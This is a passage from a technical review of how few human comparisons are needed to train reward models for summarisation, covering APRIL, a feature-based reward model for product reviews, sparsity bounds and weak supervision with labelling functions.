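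With ten comparisons, then, the heuristic contributed most of the mixture's performance and the comparisons refined it. This does not yet show a saving in labels. Measuring one would require finding how many comparisons the learned score needs by itself to match the mixture at ten.

The evidence on active querying is mixed. In the 2018 experiment, the correlation stayed between 0.303 and 0.310 with ten randomly chosen comparisons, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing the questions well. Simpson and colleagues gave the same kind of learner 20 comparisons and slightly richer features, and found that choosing the questions accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. They scored the quality of the top 1% of the ranking, with 1 as the ideal. Averaged over the three collections, the heuristic alone scored 0.570, random questions raised this to 0.627, and uncertainty-based questions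 raised it to 0.641. The two experiments used different budgets, features, measures and values of λ, any of which could explain the disagreement.

Simpson and colleagues also improved how the heuristic is used. APRIL adds it to the learned score only after the reader has answered all the questions. Their Bayesian model instead uses the heuristic as its first estimate of every candidate's quality and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. The reader then compares the current favourite with the candidate that offers the largest expected improvement. With 20 comparisons, this scored 0.683, against 0.650 when the same model added the heuristic afterwards. With random questions, however, using the heuristic as a first estimate lowered the score from 0.623 to 0.584. The first estimate seems to have helped mainly by steering the questions towards good candidates.

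They also replaced the heuristic with SUPERT, an automatic criterion that uses a language model to compare a summary with important sentences from the articles. Without any comparisons, SUPERT scored 0.628, the same as the older heuristic with 20 random comparisons per topic. The advantage mostly disappeared under the improved questioning method, which scored 0.689 starting from SUPERT and 0.683 starting from the older heuristic.

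### Simulated readers who judge by ROUGE

All the results so far come from simulated readers. In 2018, each reader's true opinion of a summary was a weighted sum of three ROUGE scores:

$$U^*(y) = \frac{R_1(y)}{0.47} + \frac{R_2(y)}{0.22} + \frac{R_{SU4}(y)}{0.18}$$

R₁ and R₂ are ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, and R_SU4 also counts pairs of words with a few other words between them. Each denominator is close to the best score an extractive summary can reach, so an excellent summary has a total of about 3. The 2019 paper multiplies the sum by 10/3 to give a scale from 0 to 10. Simpson and colleagues simulated readers in the same way.

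The experiments therefore show how quickly a system can recover a ROUGE score from a few noisy comparisons, and most of them also use ROUGE to judge the final summaries. So the saving is partly in recovering an automatic metric that only weakly matches human judgements of individual summaries. Gao and colleagues defended using ROUGE by citing an earlier finding that it correlates well with people's preferences.

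The simulation also leaves out differences between readers. The introduction to the 2019 paper justifies asking a reader on the grounds that readers want different things from the same articles, but every simulated reader of a topic has the same preferences, set by the same reference summaries.

To find out how people really choose, Gao and colleagues checked the choices of the twelve volunteers they had timed, each of whom compared ten pairs of summaries. When two summaries were about 1 point apart on the ten-point scale, 7 of the 12 chose the one with the higher score in a pair the paper prints as an example. When they were 5 points apart, all 12 did. The team modelled this as

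$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U^*(A) - U^*(B)}{m}\right)$$

where a larger m means more errors. The best fit was m = 2.14, which implies that readers pick the higher-scoring summary 61% of the time for a gap of 1 point, 80% for 3 points and 91% for 5. Some of these "errors" may be real differences in taste, because the model counts any disagreement with ROUGE as noise. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: real users may make systematic errors, while the simulated ones err at random.

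On the smaller scale used in the 2018 paper, the fitted value equals 0.64, which lies between two of the noise settings tested there, 0.3 and 1. Ten actively chosen comparisons raised the rank correlation from 0.304 to 0.339 at the 0.3 setting and to 0.310 at the 1 setting. With readers as noisy as the volunteers, the correlation would probably fall between 0.310 and 0.339, well below the 0.370 reached with error-free choices.

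### Tests with real readers

In 2018, seven human readers all preferred APRIL's summary to SPPI's on each of three topics. However, both systems had built those summaries from ten error-free choices by a simulated reader.

The 2019 tests are more realistic. Seven people each made ten comparisons on three topics, then chose between the summary adapted to them and the one produced by the heuristic alone. Six preferred the adapted summary on the first topic, five on the second and four on the third, for a total of 15 choices out of 21. Random choices would produce at least 15 about 4% of the time if the judgements were independent, but they probably weren't fully independent, since the same seven people judged all three topics.

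On the third topic, John Lennon, the adapted summaries scored 0.75 points lower than the heuristic's on the ROUGE-based scale, yet most readers preferred them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between ROUGE and real judgement. They also cite a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real preferences as confirmation of the reader model, but it rests on three topics and has a p-value of 0.197, so it confirms very little.

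In a second test, readers preferred APRIL's summaries to SPPI's 82% of the time on one topic and 75% on another, and were evenly split on the third. The team drew the APRIL summaries at random from those made in the first test, so readers usually judged a summary adapted to someone else, which tests general quality more than personal fit.

Even if the benefit is real, ten comparisons per topic can be a lot of work for a reader. The volunteers needed 43 seconds per choice, so a reader would spend about seven minutes to get one 100-word summary. The 11 summaries read in that time are together nearly a fifth as long as a typical set of articles from DUC 2004. The learned weights apply only to that reader and topic, so the next topic requires another ten choices. After about 6,500 topics, the total would equal the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI used to train a summariser that needs no comparisons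 from its readers. APRIL is better suited to a reader with an unusual need than to large-scale summarisation.

### Reusing earlier data

Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022), in *Make The Most of Prior Data*, kept the interactive setting but trained one summariser across many documents, so that a choice made on one document could help with later ones. Their 110-million-parameter summariser decides whether to include each sentence. They first trained it on documents with human-written summaries. For each new document, it then produced two summaries and a simulated reader chose one. The system then updated a reward model, followed by the summariser, using PPO with a KL penalty for the summariser.

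They reduced the number of choices needed by reusing old documents during this training. For each new document, the system also trained on one from a pool of 5,000, selected either because it resembled the new document or because the current summariser received a low reward on it. On posts from the Reddit forum TIFU, the version that used similar documents reached a ROUGE-1 score of 28.6 after 64 choices, compared with 26.0 without old documents. On US congressional bills, it scored 30.3 after 96 choices, compared with 29.4 without them. Randomly selected old documents made the summariser worse than using none, so the benefit came from how the documents were selected.

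Automatic criteria entered through the reward model, which Nguyen and colleagues trained in advance on three kinds of artificial preference pairs:

- a document's own summary beats a summary of a different document
- a longer machine summary beats a shorter one
- a human-written summary beats a machine summary of similar length

A program can make the first two kinds without human judgement. On the Reddit posts, the summariser improved faster with all three kinds than with the third alone. Nguyen and colleagues also report that their reward model predicted preferences better than APRIL's, but that test included the artificial pairs on topic and length, which APRIL's heuristic was not designed to judge. In a fairer test, they trained the same summariser with each reward, and their own gave higher ROUGE scores on all three datasets.

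The small number of choices is only part of the human work, because the summariser and its reward model had already learned from thousands of human-written summaries, which APRIL does not need. The simulated reader again preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score, apart from a 10% chance of choosing at random, so the experiment has the same weakness as APRIL's. The rule that longer is better could also strengthen the kind of length bias that OpenAI's model learned from its labellers.

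## Product-review summaries judged on seven features and 940 comparisons

APRIL had to learn 200 weights from ten choices. Nath and colleagues, from IIT Bombay and the online retailer Flipkart, made the learning problem much smaller by giving their reward model seven quality scores for each summary instead of its text. They trained the model on 940 comparisons and claim that this approach cuts the preference data needed by a factor of more than 21.

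The task is opinion summarisation, turning many customer reviews of a product into one short text. A good summary mentions the aspects of the product that buyers discuss, such as battery life or fit, and accurately reports what they think of each.

### Seven scores for each summary

The team chose the features after long discussions with experts from an e-commerce platform. They then prompted Mistral-7B, an open language model from 2023, with written rules for scoring every summary from 0 to 5 on each feature. The table's last two columns give the average scores of the summaries that people preferred and rejected in the 940 comparisons.

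| Feature | What earns a high score | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | Mentions every aspect that the reviews discuss | 3.69 | 2.84 |
| Opinion faithfulness | Reports each opinion correctly | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Opinion coverage | Includes all the opinions | 3.92 | 3.22 |
| Relevance | Keeps to the product under review | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Conciseness | Is complete, with no phrase to spare | 4.05 | 3.44 |
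| Hallucination | Contains nothing that the reviews do not support | 3.99 | 2.79 |
| Language correctness | Follows the rules of grammar | 4.50 | 3.32 |

The name of the hallucination feature is misleading, since a higher score means less invention.

Three annotators made the comparisons, all of them researchers who had published on language processing and had long worked on opinion summarisation. For each comparison they had two summaries and about 13 reviews totalling 641 words. Their agreement was 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Calculating agreement requires several people to judge the same pairs, so the 940 comparisons represent more than 940 human judgements, or 2,820 if all three annotators judged every pair.

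The reward model is a small neural network f. Writing c(x, y) for the list of seven scores, the reward is f(c(x, y)), and training minimises the average of the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(c(x,y_w)) - f(c(x,y_l))\big)$$

The equation in the preprint swaps the two summaries, which would train the network to score the rejected one higher. This is probably a misprint, because the trained reward favoured the qualities the annotators favoured.

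The comparisons show which quality matters more when two of them conflict. For example, two summaries of kettle reviews might both score 4 on five of the features. One reads smoothly but contains an invented detail, so it scores 5 for language and 3 for hallucination. The other is clumsy but accurate, so it scores 3 for language and 5 for hallucination. Their plain averages are equal. But if the network has learned to add 0.5 to the reward for each point on hallucination and 0.1 for each point on language, the accurate summary's reward is higher by 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the model predicts that 69% of people would choose it.

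### Training on stored summaries

The policy was BART-Large, a model with about 400 million parameters. The team had no large set of human-written summaries to train it on, so they used Mistral-7B to generate summaries for 20,763 products. Each product got up to three good summaries, three slightly bad ones and three very bad ones, 184,620 in total.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, Mistral-7B would have had to score each new summary on all seven features, which Nath and colleagues found took too much computation. They instead scored the stored summaries in advance, producing about 1.3 million scores, and used PPO with a KL penalty to make the high-scoring summaries more likely. The deliberately bad summaries gave the policy examples of what to avoid. Training on a fixed set also gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

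### Why fewer features need fewer comparisons

A reward model with few weights needs fewer comparisons to set them. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, put this in mathematical form. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Let g be the true difference in reward between the two summaries of a pair, and ĝ the difference according to the learned weights. The error over n comparisons is

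$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat g_i - g_i)^2$$

The lowest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Chance variation in people's choices adds an error proportional to 1/n for each independent weight, and there are d weights. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same error.

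With seven features and 940 comparisons, d/n is 0.0074. A reward model that reads text usually uses many more features, which are numbers computed by a language model. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that Yao and colleagues used, produces 2,048 of them. Keeping d/n at 0.0074 would then require about 275,000 comparisons.

That figure overstates the advantage of choosing features by hand, because most of the 2,048 numbers may be irrelevant to people's choices. If only k of them matter, but nobody knows which, Yao and colleagues prove that the lowest guaranteed error is proportional to

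$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

The logarithm accounts for the extra data needed to find the right features. There are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose seven features from 2,048, so identifying the right set takes at least 65 yes-or-no answers, even if every answer is reliable. For k = 7 and d = 2,048, k log(d/k) is about 40. At the same ratio as 940 comparisons for seven known features, this would require about 5,300 comparisons. Knowing in advance which seven features matter therefore reduces the number of comparisons by an estimated factor of about 6. Dividing 2,048 by seven would suggest a factor of nearly 300.

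These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the formulas leave out constants that may differ between the two cases. The formulas also assume a weighted sum, while the Flipkart reward model is a neural network. Even a network with 16 hidden units would have 145 parameters, so d = 7 is the most favourable case.

Searching through every possible set of k features would take far too long. The practical method is to add a charge to the loss:

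$$\text{loss} + \mu \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

Here w_j is the weight of feature j and μ sets the size of the penalty. A feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty it adds. The method comes close to the best possible error if the features are not too strongly correlated. Otherwise the guaranteed error bound is weaker, proportional to the square root of k log(d)/n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

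Yao and colleagues tried this on two public preference datasets, neither devoted to summaries. They kept Llama-3.2-1B fixed and trained only the final 2,048 weights. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% on the first dataset and also helped on the second, at every number of comparisons they tried. With 800 comparisons, close to the 940 used for Flipkart, the method kept 92 features, about 4.5% of the total. With 3,200, it kept about 7.5%. When they trained the whole language model, the gain fell to 0.9%. The results support the theory, but Yao and colleagues did not compare the method with features chosen by experts, so it is unclear which approach would have done better on product reviews.

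### What a missing feature costs

A short list of features can omit something people care about. Suppose nine of ten buyers praise a kettle and one reports a leak. One summary reads "Most buyers like the kettle, though one reports a leak", and another reads "Some buyers like the kettle and some report a leak." None of the seven features, as Nath and colleagues define them, measures how many reviewers hold each opinion. Both summaries mention the same aspects and opinions, so they could receive the same seven scores. The reward model would then predict an even split in preferences, however many people preferred the first summary.

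To put numbers on this, suppose that the proportion of reviewers matters to readers, and that a summary which conveys it correctly deserves an extra 1.0 of reward. For two summaries that are otherwise equal, 73% of people would then choose the better one, but the model predicts 50%. Let the summaries differ in this way in a fifth of all pairs, independently of the seven features. The missing feature adds 0.2 × 1² = 0.2 to the average squared error:

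$$E \approx \frac{d}{n} + 0.2$$

The constant in front of d/n is set to 1 for simplicity. The table compares this model with one that includes the eighth feature and one that learns weights for 2,048 text features, which are assumed to capture everything relevant.

| Comparisons | Seven features, one missing | All eight features | 2,048 text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 0.207 | 0.009 | Too few to fix the weights |
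| 5,000 | 0.201 | 0.002 | 0.410 |
| 20,000 | 0.200 | below 0.001 | 0.102 |
| 100,000 | 0.200 | below 0.001 | 0.020 |

The seven-feature model hardly improves after 940 comparisons, because nearly all its remaining error comes from the missing feature. The text model starts much worse but overtakes it at about 10,000 comparisons. The penalty on weights described above could greatly reduce that number. If the missing feature were correlated with some of the seven, their weights would partly compensate for it, and the permanent error would be smaller.

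The table also suggests that seven features may have been too few. With 940 comparisons, each additional feature raises the first term by only 1/940, or about 0.001. Leaving out a feature would help only if its absence added less than that to the error. A developer in this position could add a dozen plausible features and use the comparisons to fit their weights.

Errors in the scores cause a similar problem. If Mistral-7B misses a certain kind of false claim, training on more comparisons can reduce the weight the network gives the hallucination score, but those claims will still go undetected. Nath and colleagues found that the scores worked well for product reviews, but warn that the scorer may need fine-tuning in another domain.

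### Results against other systems

The strongest earlier system in the comparison came from *Synthesize, if you do not have* (Siledar, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), which shares some authors with the new paper. Like much work in this field, the system relied on synthetic training data, in which one review of a product is treated as a summary of the others. On the original Amazon benchmark of 32 products, it scored 21.50 on ROUGE-L, compared with 16.90 for the new model.

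Nath and colleagues blame the reference summaries. The benchmark's creators wrote them to read like reviews, often in the first person ("I think the quality has come down over the years"), so a model trained to imitate reviews has an advantage. This explanation has some support from human judges, who preferred the new model's summary on 59% of products and the reference on 28%.

The team therefore also used revised benchmarks, which they credit to *Product Description and QA Assisted Self-Supervised Opinion Summarization* by Siledar, Rangaraju and colleagues. That paper introduced MEDOS, a summariser that draws on product descriptions and customers' questions as well as reviews. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the original Amazon benchmark and three revised ones, whose names end in R. Every model except MEDOS uses BART-Large and the new training data.

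| Model | Amazon | Amazon-R | Flipkart-R | Oposum+-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDOS | 20.97 | 14.69 | 16.59 | 15.92 |
| DPO on the 940 pairs | 14.27 | 15.03 | 18.62 | 18.55 |
| Supervised training | 16.91 | 18.07 | 22.56 | 20.35 |
| Reward: plain average of the seven scores | 16.77 | 18.81 | 22.74 | 21.74 |
| Reward: learned from artificial preferences | 17.35 | 18.61 | 22.97 | 22.23 |
| Reward: learned from the 940 comparisons | 16.90 | 19.23 | 23.30 | 22.02 |

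Most of the improvement over MEDOS comes from the training data. On Amazon-R, supervised training on summaries written by Mistral-7B accounts for 3.38 of the 4.54 points gained. Reinforcement learning with a plain average of the scores adds 0.74, and learning from human preferences how to combine the scores adds the remaining 0.42.

The artificial preferences in the fifth row required no human judgement. The team assumed that a summary Mistral-7B wrote to be "good" was better than one it wrote to be "slightly bad", and that both were better than one it wrote to be "very bad". On Oposum+-R, the reward learned from these preferences did slightly better than the one learned from human preferences.

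DPO did poorly. Its summaries averaged 138 words on the Amazon benchmark, compared with 82 for the model trained with the learned reward. In the 940 comparisons, the preferred summaries averaged 85 words and the rejected ones 67, so DPO may have learned the preference for longer summaries and exaggerated it. However, the result does not isolate the effect of learning from features instead of text, because DPO learned from at most 1,880 summaries, two for each comparison, while the learned reward could apply the annotators' preferences to 184,620 stored summaries.

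### What the comparisons added

Human judges preferred the new model to the 2023 system on 68% of the 32 Amazon products and preferred the 2023 system on 25%. Chance alone would favour the new model by at least this much less than 1% of the time. But the judges also preferred a model trained on the plain average of the same seven scores, without human comparisons, to the 2023 system, by 56% to 25%. Adding the human comparisons therefore raised the number of wins over the 2023 system from about 18 to 22.

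The plain average is the best baseline for measuring their value because the two models differ only in how the reward combines the scores. The table shows which model's summaries the judges preferred. Three experts ranked the Amazon summaries, and GPT-4 ranked those for all three benchmarks. Nath and colleagues' fractions do not always add up to 100%.

| Benchmark | Judge | Learned combination | Tie | Plain average |
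|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (32 products) | Experts | 46% | 18% | 31% |
| Amazon (32 products) | GPT-4 | 46% | 9% | 44% |
| Oposum+ (60 products) | GPT-4 | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Flipkart (147 products) | GPT-4 | 54% | 16% | 30% |

The experts' figures amount to about 15 wins and 10 losses, and a fair coin would give at least 15 heads in 25 tosses 21% of the time. GPT-4's judgements showed almost no difference on Amazon and Oposum+. The Flipkart result, about 79 wins and 44 losses, is much harder to attribute to chance, though it depends on a language model's judgement. ROUGE-L scores also improved on all six revised benchmarks, including three whose summaries also draw on product descriptions and questions, but only by 0.07 to 0.75 points. On ROUGE-1, the plain average scored higher on two of the six.

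The large effect on hallucination in the paper's main text looks like the result of a misprint. The main text gives the learned combination 4.07 and the plain average 3.09 on the Amazon benchmark, but a fuller table in the appendix gives the plain average 3.99, and that model's other scores agree to within 0.01 between the two. A true difference of 0.08 would also fit the other benchmarks, where the learned combination leads by 0.07 on Flipkart and 0.16 on Oposum+. For comparison, the standard deviation of the plain average's Amazon scores is 0.48. The scorer was again Mistral-7B, whose ratings the models had been trained to raise.

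Nath and colleagues also examined what the network had learned by raising and lowering each input by 0.1 while holding the other six fixed, recording the change in the reward, and adding up the results over many combinations of scores. Hallucination had the largest influence, which matched the annotators' main stated reason for rejecting a summary. Opinion faithfulness and aspect coverage also had a strong effect.

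Being able to inspect the reward this way is an advantage over a model that reads text, but the team acknowledges that a feature's influence is not quite the same as its importance. Features overlap, and a false opinion in a summary can lower several scores at once, so the network can put the weight on any of them and make much the same predictions.

The overlap also helps explain why equal weights did so well. The preferred summaries scored higher on all seven features, by 0.93 points on average, so a plain average already favours the summaries that people like. Learned weights make a difference only when the scores conflict, as with the smooth but inaccurate summary of the kettle reviews. The network might have learned more from comparisons chosen to contain such conflicts than from the same number of ordinary ones.

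### The claim of 21 times fewer comparisons

The factor of 21 is a ratio of dataset sizes, not an experimental result. Nath and colleagues report that earlier preference datasets contain between 20,000 and more than 200,000 comparisons, and dividing 20,000 by 940 gives 21.3. They acknowledge in a footnote that the smallest public dataset is not about opinion summarisation.

Comparing dataset sizes can overstate the reduction in comparisons needed, because earlier teams may have collected more than they needed. The reduction also depends on which dataset is used as the baseline. It falls to a factor of about 5 against the 5,000 labels that Ziegler and colleagues used to train a model to continue stories, and to about 2 against the 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's data that Gooding and Mansoor used to train reward models.

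Measuring how many comparisons the method saves would require training an ordinary reward model, one that reads the reviews and the summary, on product reviews. The team did not do this, arguing that such a model needs tens of thousands of comparisons, which would be impractical to collect for every application. That is a good reason not to build a full-sized baseline, but they could still have trained a text-based reward model on their 940 comparisons and used it to score the same stored summaries. This would have shown whether the seven features helped.

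OpenAI's scaling results suggest that the baseline might have been stronger than the team expected. If each halving of the data lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, going from 20,000 comparisons to 940 would lower it by about 4.9 points. The real loss could be much larger, since 940 is far below the range OpenAI tested. The theory of sparse rewards is also consistent with a text-based model learning from a few thousand comparisons.

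Nath and colleagues also did not measure a learning curve for their own method. They could easily have trained the seven-input network on 100, 200 and 400 comparisons and tested each version on the rest. If accuracy had levelled off at 200, the true saving could be larger than they claim. If it was still rising at 940, they stopped too early. Without either test, the experiment shows that 940 comparisons were enough to improve slightly on a plain average, but not how many comparisons the features saved.

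The budget also doesn't include the experts' help in choosing the features or the work of writing scoring instructions. A company could reuse the features and instructions across all its products, but a hospital that wanted summaries of patient records would need new ones.

### Feature-based reward models since 2025

Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the Flipkart experiment. Newer work uses features in other ways, mostly with large preference datasets.

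Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, combine features with text. Their reward has the form

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + v \cdot c(x,y) + \text{interaction terms}$$

where h is a language model's numerical representation of the text, c is a list of automatic criteria, and w and v are learned weights. The criteria are the length of a response, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it refuses the request. The text part can capture qualities missing from the list, which avoids the permanent error of the seven-feature model. But it also brings back the large number of weights that makes text-based reward models need so much data.

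The test used conversations with an AI assistant and ten language models. The best model picked the response people preferred in 72% of cases from text alone and in 83% with the four criteria added. Adding a single criterion gave 78% for toxicity, 77% for similarity, 75% for length and 74% for the refusal indicator. The gains are surprisingly large, since the text given to the model already includes any refusal or toxic phrase. Preferred responses were also only about three words longer on average than rejected ones, though an average can hide larger differences within pairs.

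The dataset contains 160,800 training comparisons, so these results measure accuracy when labels are plentiful. To show that the hybrid needs fewer comparisons, Oprea and Bâra would have to train both versions on progressively smaller samples and find how many the hybrid needs to match the text-only model.

Other researchers use similar scores to correct a reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) computes length, variety of vocabulary and sentiment with code, and uses GPT-4o to rate qualities such as flattery. It treats features such as length and flattery as shortcuts, which a reward model may learn to rely on instead of real quality. The same measurement can therefore be a useful input in one system and something to correct for in another, and human comparisons alone cannot settle which it should be. The Flipkart annotators preferred longer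 summaries because these contained more detail from the reviews, but a model given only the word count would reward padding just as much.

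## Simple rules that label extra pairs for a reward model

The Flipkart team fed quality scores into a reward model. Labelling functions are simple rules that use such scores to label extra pairs instead. Training on these noisy labels is called weak supervision. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues tested this approach in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. They used conversations with AI assistants rather than summaries, but their study is useful here because they varied the number of original labels and trained a baseline at each size, which Nath and colleagues did not do.

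### Writing the rules

The original labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, came from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful and less harmful of two replies. In MT-Bench, the people who compared answers from six language models were mostly graduate students. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so any labels saved there are GPT-4's rather than people's. The team also used a rescored version of UltraFeedback. For the three large datasets, they set aside 10% for testing, kept between 1% and 10% of the original labels, and relabelled the rest by rule. MT-Bench was too small for this, so they generated 24,160 new pairs of answers with two open models.

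To find rules, the team looked for measurable differences between chosen and rejected replies. Chosen replies were usually longer, harder to read and less varied in vocabulary. The team measured reading ease with the Flesch formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word, and vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total. Each difference became a labelling function, which gives no label if the two replies score the same or fall outside the range where the difference seemed to matter. In the table, coverage is the share of pairs that a rule labels, and accuracy is the share of those labels that match the original.

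| Prefer the reply with | HH-RLHF coverage | HH-RLHF accuracy | MT-Bench coverage | MT-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words | 88.5% | 52.4% | 95.3% | 70.0% |
| Harder text | 74.5% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| Less varied vocabulary | 50.8% | 53.7% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| More positive language | 83.7% | 52.4% | 69.9% | 59.4% |
| More numbers | 7.0% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Fewer harmful words | 4.4% | 57.8% | Not used | Not used |

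Another rule counted offensive words. It was 60% accurate on HH-RLHF but labelled only about 190 pairs, so the standard error is 3.6 points. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, choosing by length matched the labellers' choices 56% to 57% of the time, which suggests that the accuracy of rules for summaries would fall between the accuracies on these two datasets.

### Combining the votes

A Snorkel label model turns the votes into a probability. If the rules make independent errors, and the two replies are equally likely to be the better one before any rule votes, the calculation is a weighted vote:

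$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ better})}{P(B \text{ better})} = \sum_j v_j \log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

Here v_j is 1 if rule j picks A, −1 if it picks B and 0 if it abstains, and a_j is the rule's accuracy. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) uses a label model of this kind, fitted on a small annotated dataset.

The plain summary of the library notice has more words than the copied one (18 against 13) and is slightly harder to read, so two rules pick it. The copied one repeats the word "on", so the vocabulary rule picks the copied one. With the MT-Bench accuracies, the sum is 0.85 + 0.42 − 0.48 = 0.79, which gives the plain summary a probability of 69%. With the HH-RLHF accuracies, the same votes give it 51%.

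Ratner and colleagues designed Snorkel to estimate the rules' accuracies without any correct labels, from how often the rules agree. Suppose three rules have accuracies of 70%, 60% and 62%. If they err independently, the 70% rule will agree with the other two on 54.0% and 54.8% of pairs, and those two will agree with each other on 52.4%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies fits these three figures, so one can calculate the accuracies from the agreement rates. Hauptvogel and colleagues used the part of their data that had original labels to calibrate the model.

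The combined votes matched 53.0% of the original labels on HH-RLHF, 56.6% on UltraFeedback and 64.5% on the rescored version of UltraFeedback. They matched 67.8% on MT-Bench, measured on the labels used for calibration. Combining the rules did not help on MT-Bench, where the length rule alone, with a random guess whenever it abstained, would have matched 69.0%.

Finally, the team kept the pairs the label model was most confident about, added them to the original labels and trained a reward model on both.

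### What the extra pairs added

The table gives F1 scores, which here should be close to the percentage of test pairs that the reward model gets right. For each number of original labels, the team tried several confidence thresholds.

| Data | Original labels | F1, original labels only | Best F1 with extra pairs | Extra pairs in best run | F1 with all extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 | 956 | 52.09 |
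| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.14 | 56.01 | 988 | 51.61 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 | 2,432 | 52.15 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 | 1,051 | 51.74 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 | 476 | 58.30 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.34 | 63.42 | 1,890 | 58.63 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 | 2,106 | 58.81 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 2,863 | 69.00 | 70.99 | 323 | 65.28 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.23 | 78.24 | 16,622 | 75.97 |

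On HH-RLHF, adding extra pairs lowered F1 at the two larger label budgets and raised it by less than a point at the two smaller ones. Those gains may be due to chance. With 1,448 human labels, adding 1,051 extra pairs raised F1 to 54.06, but adding 871 or 1,500 left it slightly below the baseline. The team also picked the best run using the same test set that produced the reported score, which favours runs that scored well by chance.

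The gains on UltraFeedback are more consistent. With 2,419 original labels, every addition of between 498 and 5,518 pairs raised F1, but adding 21,242 reduced it to 59.28. The best set of extra pairs raised F1 by 2.1 points to 63.42, while doubling the original labels to 4,838 raised it by about 3. By interpolation, reaching 63.42 with GPT-4's labels alone would take about 3,900 of them, so the rules saved nearly 40% of the labels in the best run.

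MT-Bench shows the largest gain, 7 points, but its test set has only 386 items, so a single score has a standard error of about 2 points. All 13 runs with extra pairs beat the baseline, by 3 points on average. That average is a better estimate of the benefit than the best run's gain, although all 13 comparisons use the same baseline run.

The smaller label budgets also don't count all the labels used to choose the rules. The team chose them by studying 10% of each large dataset, so the run with 1,448 human labels benefited from what the team had learned from 14,472.

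Extra rule-made labels often become less useful as reliable ones accumulate. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that, on most of the language datasets it tested, training directly on correct labels could beat weak supervision once there were more than ten correct labels per class. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, object that such benchmarks often use simplistic tasks and poorly written rules. Judging preferences is harder, which may be why extra pairs still helped on UltraFeedback even with thousands of original labels.

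### How much a noisy label is worth

The accuracy of the extra labels explains much of this pattern. Suppose people choose the summary with better coverage in 60% of pairs. If the extra labels match those choices 70% of the time and their errors are random, they will favour the summary with better coverage in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of pairs. The lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. In general, labels with accuracy p multiply this lead by 2p − 1.

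The random variation in a percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a lead that is 0.4 times as large therefore takes 1/0.4², or about 6, times as many labels. So n noisy labels are worth about

$$(2p-1)^2\, n$$

labels from people. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 labels are worth 160. At 53%, they are worth fewer than 4. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same rule for a version of DPO that corrects for random errors at a known rate.

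The 130,248 extra pairs for HH-RLHF have a measured label accuracy of 53.0%, which makes them equivalent to about 460 human labels. That would add a third to a set of 1,448 human labels but only 3% to a set of 14,472, which is why gains shrink as the number of human labels grows.

However, training gets this value only if it gives noisy labels less weight. Hauptvogel and colleagues describe filtering the extra pairs by confidence but not weighting them. If n_h reliable labels and n_w noisy ones count equally, the mixture is worth about

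$$\frac{\big(n_h + (2p-1)\,n_w\big)^2}{n_h+n_w}$$

reliable labels. The expression in brackets is the total signal, and the denominator is the total noise. A few noisy labels added to a large reliable set will then help only if they are more than 75% accurate. The table applies the formula to the runs that used every extra pair.

| Data | Original labels | Extra pairs | Accuracy of extra labels | Predicted worth of mixture | Change in F1 |
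|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 130,248 | 53.0% | 3,400 | −7.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 45,954 | 56.6% | 1,500 | −2.7 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 24,160 | 67.8% | 3,600 | +4.7 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 2,863 | 54,394 | 64.5% | 6,000 | −3.7 |

The formula correctly predicts the losses on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and the gain on MT-Bench, which had the most accurate rules and the fewest original labels. For the rescored data, it predicts that the mixture would be worth twice the original labels, but the score fell.

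It also cannot easily explain the best UltraFeedback run. The 1,890 extra pairs would have to be about 95% accurate to have the same effect as about 1,500 original labels. Confident labels should be more accurate than average, but 95% is far above 57%. Part of the gain may be due to luck in picking the best run. The larger training set also gives the model more updates, which may have contributed. A control run that trained for longer on the original labels would have tested this.

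### Errors that more pairs do not remove

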